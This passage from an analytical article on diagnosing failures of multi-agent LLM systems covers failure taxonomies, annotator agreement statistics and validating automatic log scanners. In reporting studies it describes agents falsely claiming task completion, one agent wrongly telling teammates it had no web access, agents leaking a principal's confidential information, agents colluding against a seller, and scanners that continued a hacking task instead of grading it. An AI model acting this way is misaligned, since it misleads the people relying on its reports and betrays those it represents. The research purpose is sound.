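The weakest models lost about half their solo score, and more capable models lost less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on questions about relationships, and least on constraint puzzles such as seating plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better as pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

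Sun and colleagues traced the losses to four faults in the conversation. An agent states something that neither agent's information supports, fails to ask its partner for a missing fact, doesn't combine the two halves before answering, or accepts the partner's answer without working through it again. About 67% of failed runs showed at least two of these faults, and 13% showed none.

In one run, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route on a street map. Only one agent could see the walls, and it swapped rows and columns when it described the combined map, which put several walls in the wrong places. The other agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned its route around walls that weren't there. MAST would probably classify this as incorrect verification, which fits the second agent's mistake but leaves out the first agent's misreading that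 led to it.

The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each fault. These recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 percentage points). Dropping the instruction to rework the partner's answer cut the recovery to about 10%, the largest drop from removing any one of the four. So part of the problem was design, since a few extra sentences fixed it without changing the model. But most of the loss remained, and its size depended heavily on which model was playing.

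These results come from pairs of agents solving artificial puzzles, so they may not apply to other teams. Three agents can misunderstand one another in more ways than two can, and a software team can share files instead of describing everything in messages.

### Debates that settle on the wrong answer

Some teams have no division of labour. In a debate, several agents answer the same question independently, read one another's answers and explanations, and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on medical, financial, ethical, coding and general-knowledge questions, and 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Their taxonomy is based on the 3,211 wrong-answer debates that lasted more than one round.

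Unlike the Berkeley researchers, Pitre and colleagues chose six broad categories in advance: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from mistakes, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. Language models then summarised each failed debate, proposed narrower labels and grouped similar ones.

To test the taxonomy, the researchers had three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and describe what went wrong before seeing the labels. The researchers could match 93.4% of the errors described to a specific label and 98.1% to a broad category. Withholding the taxonomy was useful because readers who already have a list tend to see the errors on it. But the test was still fairly easy to pass, because the six categories are broad enough to cover almost any mistake in a debate, and the people matching the descriptions to labels already knew the taxonomy.

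They also labelled 500 successful debates, and 91.2% of those contained at least one error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Communication | 35% | 18% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

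The last two rows are specific labels within the broader categories. Reasoning errors, like the tool-use failures on SciCode, were about equally common in both groups. Pitre and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether agents recover from mistakes. But agents whose debate ends with a wrong answer have, almost by definition, not recovered, so some of the gap in the first row restates the outcome.

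The labelling also differed between the two groups. The model that labelled successful debates was not given their outcomes, while the prompt for failed debates assumed a failure and asked for an explanation. This probably explains why communication errors look more common in successful debates than in failed ones. Pitre and colleagues say they interpret only the large gaps. The gap in premature consensus is the most useful of these, since agents can agree too early and still be right, as they did in a fifth of the successful debates.

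Agents with a correct minority answer usually failed to change the outcome, failing in 13.5% of all debates and succeeding in 5.8%. Groups kept the right answer about nine times in ten when the first-round majority had it, but reached it only about a third of the time when that majority was wrong.

Pitre and colleagues also compared debates on the same questions that differed in only one design choice. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made the group change its answer less often but did not make it right more often. At least for debates, these results are evidence against the Berkeley claim if "design" means only the structure of the team,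 but they are much more favorable to it if "design" includes what information the agents can reach.

The debating agents ran on fairly small open-weight models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The study also leaves out teams that write software or work through shared files, which make up a large part of the Berkeley data.

### Agents that work for different people

MAST assumes that all the agents on a team want the same result, which isn't true when, for instance, one company's agent negotiates with another's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents and tools and acted for its own principal, the person or organisation it represents. The 488 scenarios included legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The models were much newer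 than those in the Berkeley study and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

The taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. Agents often failed to contact a colleague unless the instructions named the documents that colleague held. One agent preparing an antitrust memo listed an expert report as "not provided" although another agent in its directory had it. In another scenario, an agent's browser tool refused a request, and the agent told its team that it had no web access. It could have reached the web from the command line, as another agent did in the same task, but its colleagues believed it.

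In all those runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that decided on its own to check another agent's factual claim against a source. Checks happened when the procedure required them, for example when a release process automatically compared two files.

They mapped each of their modes to the nearest one in MAST:

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same failure | 5 | Submitting work before a colleague has replied, which matches premature termination |
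| A more serious form | 6 | Treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence itself |
| A changed meaning | 2 | Disclosing private information |
| No counterpart | 7 | Colluding with other buyers against a seller |

Information withholding shows the change in meaning most clearly. MAST counts it as a failure, but a seller's agent is supposed to withhold its client's lowest acceptable price, so in a negotiation the failure is to reveal it. In one run, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement and passed all ten automatic checks, even though the supplier's agent had told the customer something the supplier wanted kept confidential.

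Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that three MAST failure modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise when each agent keeps its own history. This is hard to accept for the first two, because Sebin and colleagues found both in an agent working alone. Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe agents that kept asking other agents for records after being told the records were unavailable, which looks very much like step repetition.

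Automatic tagging produced most of the labels, and people checked the most important ones, so the taxonomy may be missing some failures. Each developer's models also ran only in a scaffold suited to them, so differences between models could come from the scaffold. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore make claims about which failures occur but not about how often each model produces them.

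## Measuring whether readers assign the same cause

A codebook should lead different readers to the same cause for the same run. Researchers test this by having two or more people label the same runs separately and measuring how often their labels match.

Two readers can assign the same cause and both be wrong. Two people who read the archive run from the top might both write that the model ignored the rule about withdrawn records, when the scaffold had deleted that rule. The analyst learns more when readers disagree, because either a reader missed something, the definitions are unclear, or the log does not contain enough evidence to determine the cause.

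### Four measures

Percentage agreement is the share of runs to which two readers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree on about half of the runs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when two readers each give every run one label:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. For each category, the share of runs that one reader put in it is multiplied by the share that the other reader put in it, and pₑ is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, which treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

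Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers. For each run, the analyst calculates the share of reader pairs that agree. If two readers label a run "context loss" and a third labels it "tool misuse", one of the three pairs agrees. The average share over all runs replaces pₒ. To get pₑ, the analyst pools all the labels, squares each category's share of them and adds the squares. Every run needs the same number of labels, but different runs can have different readers.

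Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of readers, even if some skipped some runs. It can also count small differences as less disagreement than large ones, which suits ordered grades such as a severity score from 0 to 3. For unordered categories with no missing labels, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

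All of these need adapting when a run can have several causes. The simplest way is to treat each cause as a yes-or-no question and compute a separate kappa for it. Pitre and colleagues, who gave each failed debate several labels, instead divided the number of labels that both readers chose by the number that at least one chose. This measure, called Jaccard similarity, does not correct for chance.

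### Why rare causes score low

Suppose two readers check 100 failed runs for false claims of completion. Both say yes to 8 runs and no to 82. They split on the other 10, with each reader saying yes to five of them. They agree on 90% of the runs. Each reader said yes 13 times and no 87 times, so

pₑ = (0.13 × 0.13) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 0.774

κ = (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56

Now suppose false claims are common. Both readers say yes to 45 runs and no to 45, and they again disagree on 10, with each reader saying yes to five of them. Agreement is still 90%, but pₑ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.80.

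| | Rare cause | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / both no / split | 8 / 82 / 10 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| When one reader says yes, the other does too | 62% | 90% |

PABAK and AC1 are alternatives to kappa for cases where one answer dominates. PABAK is 2pₒ − 1. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q) for a yes-or-no label, where q is the average share of yes answers. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) recommends both because kappa falls mechanically when one class is much larger than the other. The recommendation has some merit, since the readers in both columns disagreed equally often. But the last row is more useful for identifying *which* runs contain a false claim. In the rare case, a second reader confirms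 only 8 of every 13 claims that the first one found. PABAK is the same in both columns despite that difference, and AC1 is higher in the rare case.

Percentage agreement is even more misleading for rare causes. If one reader found 13 false claims and the other found none, they would still agree on 87% of the runs, but their kappa would be zero.

Real studies show the same effect. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud services, two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of their decisions about failure-mode labels, but kappa was only 0.53. On another set of labels, they agreed 98% of the time and kappa was 0.73. So the rule of thumb about 0.6 and 0.8 means little unless the analyst also reports how common each label is.

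Small samples make agreement on rare causes even harder to measure. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.56 runs from about 0.30 to 0.82. If a cause affected 2% of runs, 100 runs would contain about two cases, and kappa would depend almost entirely on one or two judgements. An analyst interested in such a cause can add runs that probably contain it, but should report agreement on them separately, because making the cause more common changes kappa even if the readers are no better at spotting it.

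### Agreement after discussion

Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, the Berkeley taxonomy, after three rounds in which annotators labelled five logs, discussed their differences and refined the definitions. Kappa was 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents doing research tasks, reported a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds on a sample of 50 runs.

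Figures like these probably overstate the agreement a new reader with only the codebook would achieve. People who discuss cases learn how their colleagues think, and much of this never gets into the written definitions. For example, they may settle a borderline case in conversation and forget to write down the decision. Agreement on five logs also varies a lot by chance, so a team that repeats the exercise until the score looks good will tend to stop on a lucky round.

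*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* comes closer to measuring how well a newcomer would agree with earlier labels. In its pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because readers drew the boundaries between fine-grained types differently. The researchers rewrote the definitions and froze them, then used a separate set of examples to train another annotator, who had 14 years of computer science experience. This annotator labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from the literature without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa for failure type was 0.65 on the GitHub cases and 0.72 on the literature cases. That taxonomy has 65 types and MAST has 14 modes, so the gap between these figures and MAST's 0.88 can't be attributed to discussion alone. Still, 0.65 seems a better estimate of the agreement an outside team could expect from a detailed codebook.

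Readers also agree more when they start from the same draft. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, the reviewers only accepted or rejected labels that someone else had assigned. Two causes can look acceptable for the same run, so two people may approve a label that neither would have picked. The agreement scores of 0.78 to 0.94 in *Failure as a Process* have a similar weakness, because both annotators started from the same AI-written draft, which may have led them to the same mistake.

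It also matters which judgement a kappa covers. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked whether each run of a computer-using agent succeeded, where it went wrong and what type of error it made. The reported kappa of 0.77 to 0.88 covers only whether the run succeeded, so it doesn't show that the annotators agreed about causes.

### What a forced consensus hides

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a widely used dataset of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named one responsible agent and one decisive step in each. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. When an agent had failed to find a fact online, for example, the experts had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there.

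The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until everyone agreed, rather than taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's work. The finished dataset gives one agent and one step for every log, including those the experts had disagreed on.

Later work suggests that some of this doubt was justified. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 184 logs and judged that at least 21% do not let a developer assign blame reliably. The logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Readers cannot recover a missing prompt by discussing the log, so any consensus they reach on such a log is a guess. In other logs, more than one step may be to blame, which a single agreed answer also hides.

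Discussion is a good way to produce a final label, because one reader often notices a line that another missed, but it is a mistake to measure reliability on the discussed labels. For their own dataset of 220 failures with full inputs, Chen and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha on the independent labels before resolving the uncertain cases, and got 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, also measured agreement before its two annotators talked, and reported a kappa of 0.78 for the decisive step. If the two could not settle a case, a third person labelled it alone before joining the discussion.

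(Kappa adds little for steps. In a run of 60 steps, two readers would rarely choose the same one by luck, so the corrected figure is close to the percentage. The step numbers also aren't shared categories, since step 14 of one run has nothing to do with step 14 of another.)

### A study that kept every label

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete record, covering 536 failed runs by three teams of agents on web tasks. After a training round, three people with software backgrounds independently labelled every run. They used four categories adapted from MAST, could apply several to one run, and picked one as the main category. They also marked the failing point, the earliest place in the log where someone could have acted on an error that led to the failure.

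| Question | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main category? | 0.62 | 86% |
| Did the agent break a constraint of the task? | 0.70 | 91% |
| Did it repeat itself or stall? | 0.37 | 69% |
| Did it leave a runtime problem unresolved? | 0.72 | 79% |
| Did its plan, action and outcome conflict? | 0.69 | 83% |
| Where is the failing point? | Not defined | 73.88% |

Repetition has by far the lowest kappa of these, though it sounds like the easiest to spot, because it is hard to decide when a retry stops being reasonable. Luan and colleagues count repetition only once it is clear from the log that the current plan can't work, so one justified retry or a retry with new information is fine. To apply this rule, readers have to judge what the agent should have known by then. A fixed threshold, like the three repetitions in the codebook above, would probably raise agreement,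 but it would also count some sensible retries as loops.

A fourth person then reviewed each run and could overrule the others. This adjudicator added 123 category labels that none of the three readers had chosen, 86 of them for repetition. They also removed 69 labels that at least one reader had chosen, including 16 that all three had. In 100 of the 536 runs, the final annotation as a whole matched none of the original three.

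The adjudicator probably changed more of the main categories than the kappa suggests. Pairs of readers agreed on the main category 89.9% of the time on average, so a kappa of 0.62 implies a chance agreement of about 73%. Under Fleiss' formula, that requires one category to have received at least 73% of the readers' main labels. The largest main category in the final dataset has 38%, so more than a third of the readers' main labels must differ from the final ones. The 0.62 therefore measures agreement on labels quite unlike those in the finished dataset. The adjudicator saw all the evidence the others collected and may well have been right, but nobody measured whether a second adjudicator would have made the same changes.

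We know this only because Luan and colleagues published what the adjudicator changed. Most studies give one kappa and one set of final labels.

### Agreeing that a run failed, but not why

Agreement tends to fall as the question becomes more specific. When Pitre and colleagues' annotators could see the taxonomy, their overlap was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the narrower labels. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, language-model judges agreed fairly well on whether a failure was "drift", in which a wrong fact won out over the right one. Their kappa was between 0.00 and 0.09 on why the wrong fact had won out. Two human annotators agreed on the drift question 83.3% of the time (kappa 0.43), but chose the same detailed category for only half the cases.

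Developers need specific labels, because "the agent reasoned badly" does not point to a repair. Reporting agreement for each cause shows which of those labels to trust. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) did this for two experts who read 330 cases. Their average kappa was 0.76, with a low of 0.65 for reasoning that deferred too much to authority and a high of 0.88 for groups that suppressed a correct minority view. Sun and colleagues had four experts label conversations between paired agents. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.40 on whether the agents' statements had support in the available information, so the count of unsupported statements is less certain than a single percentage would suggest.

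AI models also disagree when they are the readers. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label 1,821 runs from six tasks, including text adventures, simulated science experiments and shopping. Kappa for the failure mode ranged from 0.23 on a grid-navigation task to 0.64 on shopping. Both figures overstate agreement because the two models started from the same rule-generated draft, and the researchers computed kappa only for failures that both models had marked as central and had placed in largely overlapping steps. This excluded cases where only one model found a failure.

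Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores on two of the tasks to more complicated lists of failure modes. The number of modes does not support this, because the text adventures have six modes and a kappa of 0.30, while the science experiments have 15 modes and a kappa of 0.53. Unclear boundaries between the modes seem a likelier explanation. Having a human expert resolve the conflicts over central failures was sensible, but it would not catch a mistake that both models made. Agreement between two classifiers also does not measure how well either one matches human readers.

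### A protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these problems without much extra work.

1. Train the readers on practice runs, then freeze the codebook. Do not reuse the practice runs to measure agreement.
2. Draw a random sample for two or more people to label, covering each type of task. Add runs that probably contain rare causes as a separate sample.
3. Give each reader the runs in a different random order. Have them save a label, the supporting steps and a confidence rating before any discussion.
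4. Hide the score, the name of the model, the other readers' labels and any automatic labels, as far as the task allows.
5. For each cause, publish the number of runs where both readers said yes, both said no, or they split, along with kappa and its interval.
6. Have a third person label the disputed runs independently before hearing the arguments. Keep the original labels, and record what changed and why.
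7. Publish the cases that remain unresolved instead of forcing them into a category.

Blinding matters because readers' expectations can affect the causes they assign. Someone who knows that a run came from a weak model may blame "missing domain knowledge" where they would have looked for lost context in a stronger model's run. Dubois and colleagues also advise not telling readers what result the researcher hopes for. Hiding the score is harder, since readers can't find the cause of a failure without knowing that the run failed. One solution is for the reader to mark every error before seeing the grade, then learn the grade and the correct answer and choose the blocking failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) mixed ten successful runs with 30 failed ones for a human reader who did not know the outcomes. The reader avoided flagging the successful runs, which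 is some evidence that they were not inventing faults just because they had been asked to find them.

Counts are useful in step 5 because kappa is sometimes undefined. If neither reader ever assigns a particular cause, pₑ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, reports how often each rater used a label beside its kappa, so you can tell whether a low score comes from a rare label or from raters who used it at very different rates.

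The reasons recorded in step 6 determine what to do next. If a reader overlooked a line in the log, correcting the label is enough. If the definition was unclear, the analyst should rewrite it and measure agreement again on new runs. If the log itself is ambiguous, the analyst should mark the run as unresolved.

Measuring agreement adds a modest amount of time to the original reading. At Zhang and colleagues' pace of about 27 minutes per log, one person would need about 90 hours to label 200 runs. A second person would need about 27 hours to label 30% of them, the same share that *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* double-labelled.

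Publishing the disagreements also shows how uncertain a share is. In the worked example, each reader found false claims in 13 of the 100 failed runs, but both found them in only 8, and at least one did in 18. Reporting 13% alone could make the share look certain. An honest summary would give a range of 8% to 18%, depending on how the disputed runs are resolved.

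## Building and validating an automatic classifier of causes

At 27 minutes per log, one person would need about 450 hours to read 1,000 failed runs. With that many runs, analysts usually read a sample and use scanners to label the rest. Some scanners are fixed rules, such as a search for an error message. Others are language models that follow a rubric, the written instructions for assigning a label. Someone has to check the labels from either kind against labels assigned by people.

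Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, gather the logs into a database, explore them, refine the question, build the scanner, validate it, and use the results. Anyone who has written a codebook from logs has already done most of the first three steps.

### From a question to signals

No scanner can answer "Why did the agents fail the archive task?" directly. It can look for signals, which are observable features of a log that bear on the answer. A narrower question would be "Did the agent average all 400 records because it could no longer see the exclusion rule?" That question has three signals:

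- The scaffold cut the conversation before the averaging step.
- The rule is missing from the messages the model received at that step.
- The averaging code does not filter on status.

If only the last signal is present, the model had the rule in view and failed to use it.

A signal can appear in a single message, in a whole run or only across many runs, and this determines how much the scanner has to read. For example, the scanner can detect an error message from one tool result, but to detect a forgotten rule it has to read both the rule and the later mistake.

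The purpose of the analysis determines which mistakes matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that delete a database. Such events are rare, so a person can easily check every flag, and the scanner should miss as few as possible. When the goal is to report what share of failures a cause explains, false flags matter as much as missed cases.

### What fixed rules can catch

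Rules take little compute and return the same result every time. Dubois and colleagues include one that searches tool outputs for "command not found" and returns the command and the message number. Rules work well for causes that leave a fixed pattern in the log, but poorly for causes that depend on what the agent intended.

| Cause | What a rule can find | What needs a language model or a person |
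|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | Error text such as "syntax error", or a tool call that fails to parse | Little, unless the error text is ambiguous |
| Looping | The same request and the same result three times in a row | Loops in which the agent changes small details each time |
| Premature termination | The agent ended the run with most of its budget left | Whether the task was unfinished and a useful step remained |
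| False claim of completion | "All tests pass" in the last message, with no test command in the log | Claims in other words, and claims that a tool result contradicts |
| Context loss | A cut in the history, or a known instruction missing from a later message list | Whether the agent needed the lost information |
| Tool misuse | A few standard errors, such as a missing file | Whether the command did what the agent intended, and whether the agent read the result correctly |
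| Missing domain knowledge | Nothing reliable | Whether a fact from outside the log would have changed the method |

Rules alone are nearly enough to identify malformed commands and exact loops. For premature termination, false claims and context loss, rules can pick out the runs that a language model should read. Identifying the other two causes depends almost entirely on the language model.

Even a correct rule shows only that a failure mode occurred, not that it caused the run to fail. For example, the loop rule would flag the archive run, although the loop was not that run's blocking failure.

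Rules have an advantage over readers because they can use data that never appears in the conversation. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) assigned seven failure modes by rule, then had three language models label 150 of the failed runs without access to the rules' labels. The rules for two of the modes relied on flags recorded by the software that processed the model's output. Those flags were left out of the logs given to the language models, which never assigned either mode, although the rules had assigned them to 45 of the 150 runs. For the other five modes, the rules matched the majority label in 77% of the runs where at least two language models agreed. The paper therefore uses the labels to compare overall distributions and not to explain individual runs. The audit also doesn't measure how often the rules match human readers, because no human took part.

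### Writing the rubric

The definitions, examples and tie-breaking rules from the codebook go into the rubric. Dubois and colleagues recommend keeping everything that defines a label there, so that the scanner and the human readers work from the same text, and using the rest of the prompt only for procedure. For context loss, the instructions might read:

1. This is the log of a finished run. Grade it, and do not continue the task.
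2. Quote the message in which the agent received the information, and give its number.
3. Quote the later step where the agent needed the information and acted as if it had never had it.
4. State whether the information was in the messages the model received at that step.
5. Answer "yes", "no" or "the log does not settle it". Do not answer "yes" without both quotations.
6. If the run went wrong in a way that fits no listed cause, answer "other" and describe it.

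The first instruction is there because some scanners that Dubois and colleagues built continued the hacking task instead of grading it. Scanners can also refuse to analyse a log.

Scanners sometimes report content that is not in the log. The quotations help catch this, because a short program can check that each one appears in the message it cites. A person still needs to read some of them, since a real quotation may not support the label. Asking for the evidence before the answer also makes it easier to see where a scanner misapplied the rubric.

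The scanner may need information that isn't in the log. To identify failures caused by an agent's lack of domain knowledge, it should have a reference solution, because a language model that can't correctly average decibels won't flag an agent that averages them incorrectly.

Leaving out an "other" category, or making it hard to choose, can hide causes that the codebook lacks. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose digital agents, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label failed runs. The model's instructions were to include a category whenever the failure partly matched and to reply with only the codes. It used "other" in fewer than 0.5% of runs. The categories may have been nearly complete, but a judge told to accept partial matches has little reason to choose "other". The judge's scaffold also shortened most tool results to a few hundred characters, which would make it hard to notice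 an agent misreading one.

A judge's correct observations can go unused if its rubric lacks the right categories. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. A built-in judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It added one to 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with order confirmation or the cart's contents, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check the company relied on ignored the judge's scores, so all 220 conversations passed.

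### Inspect Scout and Docent

Analysts can use Inspect Scout, an open-source library, instead of building their own tools. It runs rules and language-model scanners over logs from Inspect and several other logging systems, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains that, by default, Scout numbers the messages, puts the analyst's question after them, and prompts the model to give an explanation that cites message numbers, with the answer on the last line.

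Some of Scout's defaults omit information needed to identify causes. Scout leaves out system messages, which often contain standing instructions, so a scanner cannot detect whether the agent disobeyed them. The default prompt also omits the limit that ended the run, although this information is available and a scanner for premature termination needs it.

Scout's default handling of compaction matters most for context loss. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout merges the conversation across the points where the scaffold shortened it. In the archive run, a scanner reading the merged log would find the exclusion rule at the top and could conclude that the model had ignored it. Scout can instead return each stretch between compactions separately, and this is the right setting for detecting context loss.

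Docent runs an analysis plan, a short program that the user's coding agent writes. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two kinds of step. A query step selects and counts runs. A reading step has a language model answer a question about each selected log, or about part of it, such as the three messages on either side of an error. The plan can require the model to give citations, and Docent hides each run's metadata from the model unless the analyst includes it.

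Transluce suggests having a model summarise the main failure in each failed run, grouping the summaries, and regrouping the largest groups until each points to a specific fix. This drafts a codebook quickly, but the groups are only hypotheses. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two logs is likely to produce a difference even when no valid one exists. It is safer to have the model measure the same thing in each log separately and then compare the numbers.

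Both tools make labels easy to produce but don't ensure that they are correct. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement*, which describes an older Docent workflow, notes that language models interpret rubrics literally and inconsistently, often focusing on a phrase in a way the analyst did not intend.

### Logs that are too long to read at once

Scanners tend to miss things in the middle of a long log. When a log exceeds the scanning model's context window, Scout splits it into parts that each fill at most 80% of the window, applies the same question to each part and combines the answers. It can, for example, label the whole run "yes" if any part got a "yes".

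Splitting a log can separate the evidence. If the exclusion rule is in the first part and the wrong average is in the third, no single part shows the context loss. The analyst can reduce this problem by adding the task instructions to every part, but that does not help with information the agent learned during the run.

Splitting a run into parts also adds false flags. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 5% of the parts that do not contain a cause, and flags a run if it flags any of its parts. If the errors are independent, the scanner will wrongly flag about 23% of five-part runs that do not have the cause (1 − 0.95⁵). A stricter rule for combining the results reduces these false flags but misses causes that appear in only one part.

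It costs less to use a rule to find a suspicious point and then show the language model only the messages around it. This works well for misread tool results because the evidence is close together. For context loss, it works only if the excerpt also includes the earlier message with the information the agent lost.

### Checking the scanner against people

Analysts should split the human-labelled runs into two sets. They use the first to write the rubric, choose examples and fix mistakes, and they look at the second only when the rubric is final. Otherwise the classifier's score partly measures how well the analysts fitted the rubric to those particular runs.

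Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 validation runs. It scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false flags, for whether the agent refused, and it chose the right one of four refusal grades 99% of the time. When the team reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents abandoned a task by calling it unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the same set again. That improved the rubric, but the second test no longer used unseen data. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model the 0.998 belongs to. Refusals are also easier to recognise than most causes of failure.

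The test sample should include runs that the scanner did not flag. Suppose that a scanner flags 300 of 1,000 failed runs for context loss. A reader who can't see the flags labels 200 flagged runs and 200 unflagged ones, and finds context loss in 178 of the first group and 23 of the second. Scaling each group back to its real size gives these estimates:

| | Context loss present | Context loss absent | Total |
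|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 267 | 33 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 347 | 653 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 267 of 300, or 89%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of runs with the cause that the scanner flags, here 267 of 347, or 77%. Specificity is the share of runs without the cause that the scanner does not flag, here 620 of 653, or 95%.

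The scanner had flagged 178 of the 201 cases in the reader's sample, which would suggest a recall of 89% without scaling. That estimate is too high because flagged runs made up half of the sample but only 30% of the batch.

An analyst who checked only the flagged runs would have learned the classifier's precision but not that it missed 80 cases. Even if a check of 100 unflagged runs found no cases, up to about 3% of the 700 unflagged runs, or 21, could still contain the cause.

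Scout compares scanner output with human labels and, according to Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, reports balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. A scanner that always answers "no" gets only 50% on this measure. Scout also lets people add labels next to the scanner's output, which is convenient but means they can see its answers while labelling. When a scanner returns a list of findings, Scout counts any label missing from the list as a "no", according to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, so a scanner that never considered a cause can still pass on every run where that cause is absent.

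### A confusion table for each cause

When a scanner chooses among several causes, a confusion table shows which ones it mixes up. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) has one for a judge that assigned causes to wrong answers from agents with a memory store. The causes included retrieval failure, where the needed information never reached the agent, and utilisation failure, where the agent had the information but didn't use it. The table compares the judge's labels with human labels for 200 wrong answers.

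| Human label | Judge: retrieval | Judge: utilisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 147 | 7 | 154 |
| Utilisation failure | 16 | 23 | 39 |

The other seven answers were hallucinations, and the overall accuracy of 85% implies that the judge identified at most one of them. Labelling every failure a retrieval failure would have given 77% accuracy. The judge identified 95% of retrieval failures but only 59% of utilisation failures. The second figure is based on 39 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 73%.

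The same judge was better at telling whether an answer was correct, with 92% accuracy and a kappa of 0.82, than at identifying the type of failure, where the published counts give a kappa of a little over 0.5. The distinction it struggled with is similar to the one between a scaffold dropping a rule and a model ignoring it, so an analyst should specifically test whether a classifier can tell those two causes apart.

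Human labels have errors too. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, and in seven of the eight disagreements one person had missed a real defect. If people miss cases that the scanner also misses, the measured recall will be too high.

### The Berkeley annotator

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* used OpenAI's o1 as a classifier to label all 1,642 of its logs. The model received each log and the definitions of the 14 failure modes. The paper tested the classifier with and without worked examples from human-labelled logs, and compared its answers with held-out expert labels.

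| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Precision | 68% | 83% |
| Recall | 62% | 77% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Adding examples raised accuracy by only five points but raised kappa from 0.58 to 0.77, because most failure modes are absent from most logs. Judging by the annotator's precision, recall and accuracy, only about 16% of the experts' yes-or-no judgements were "yes". An annotator that always answered "no" would therefore have been about 84% accurate, and chance agreement was about 74%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 26 points that the annotator achieved, which was 15/26 ≈ 0.58 without examples and 20/26 ≈ 0.77 with them.

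The examples clearly helped, but the test was small. Experts labelled 21 logs in the agreement studies, which makes at most 294 judgements across the 14 modes. About 47 of those would be "yes", or three or four per mode on average. The recall of 77% is an average over all the modes, so it gives little information about any one of them. The kappa of 0.79 on new systems does not help with this, because it measures agreement between human readers.

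### Judges that disagree

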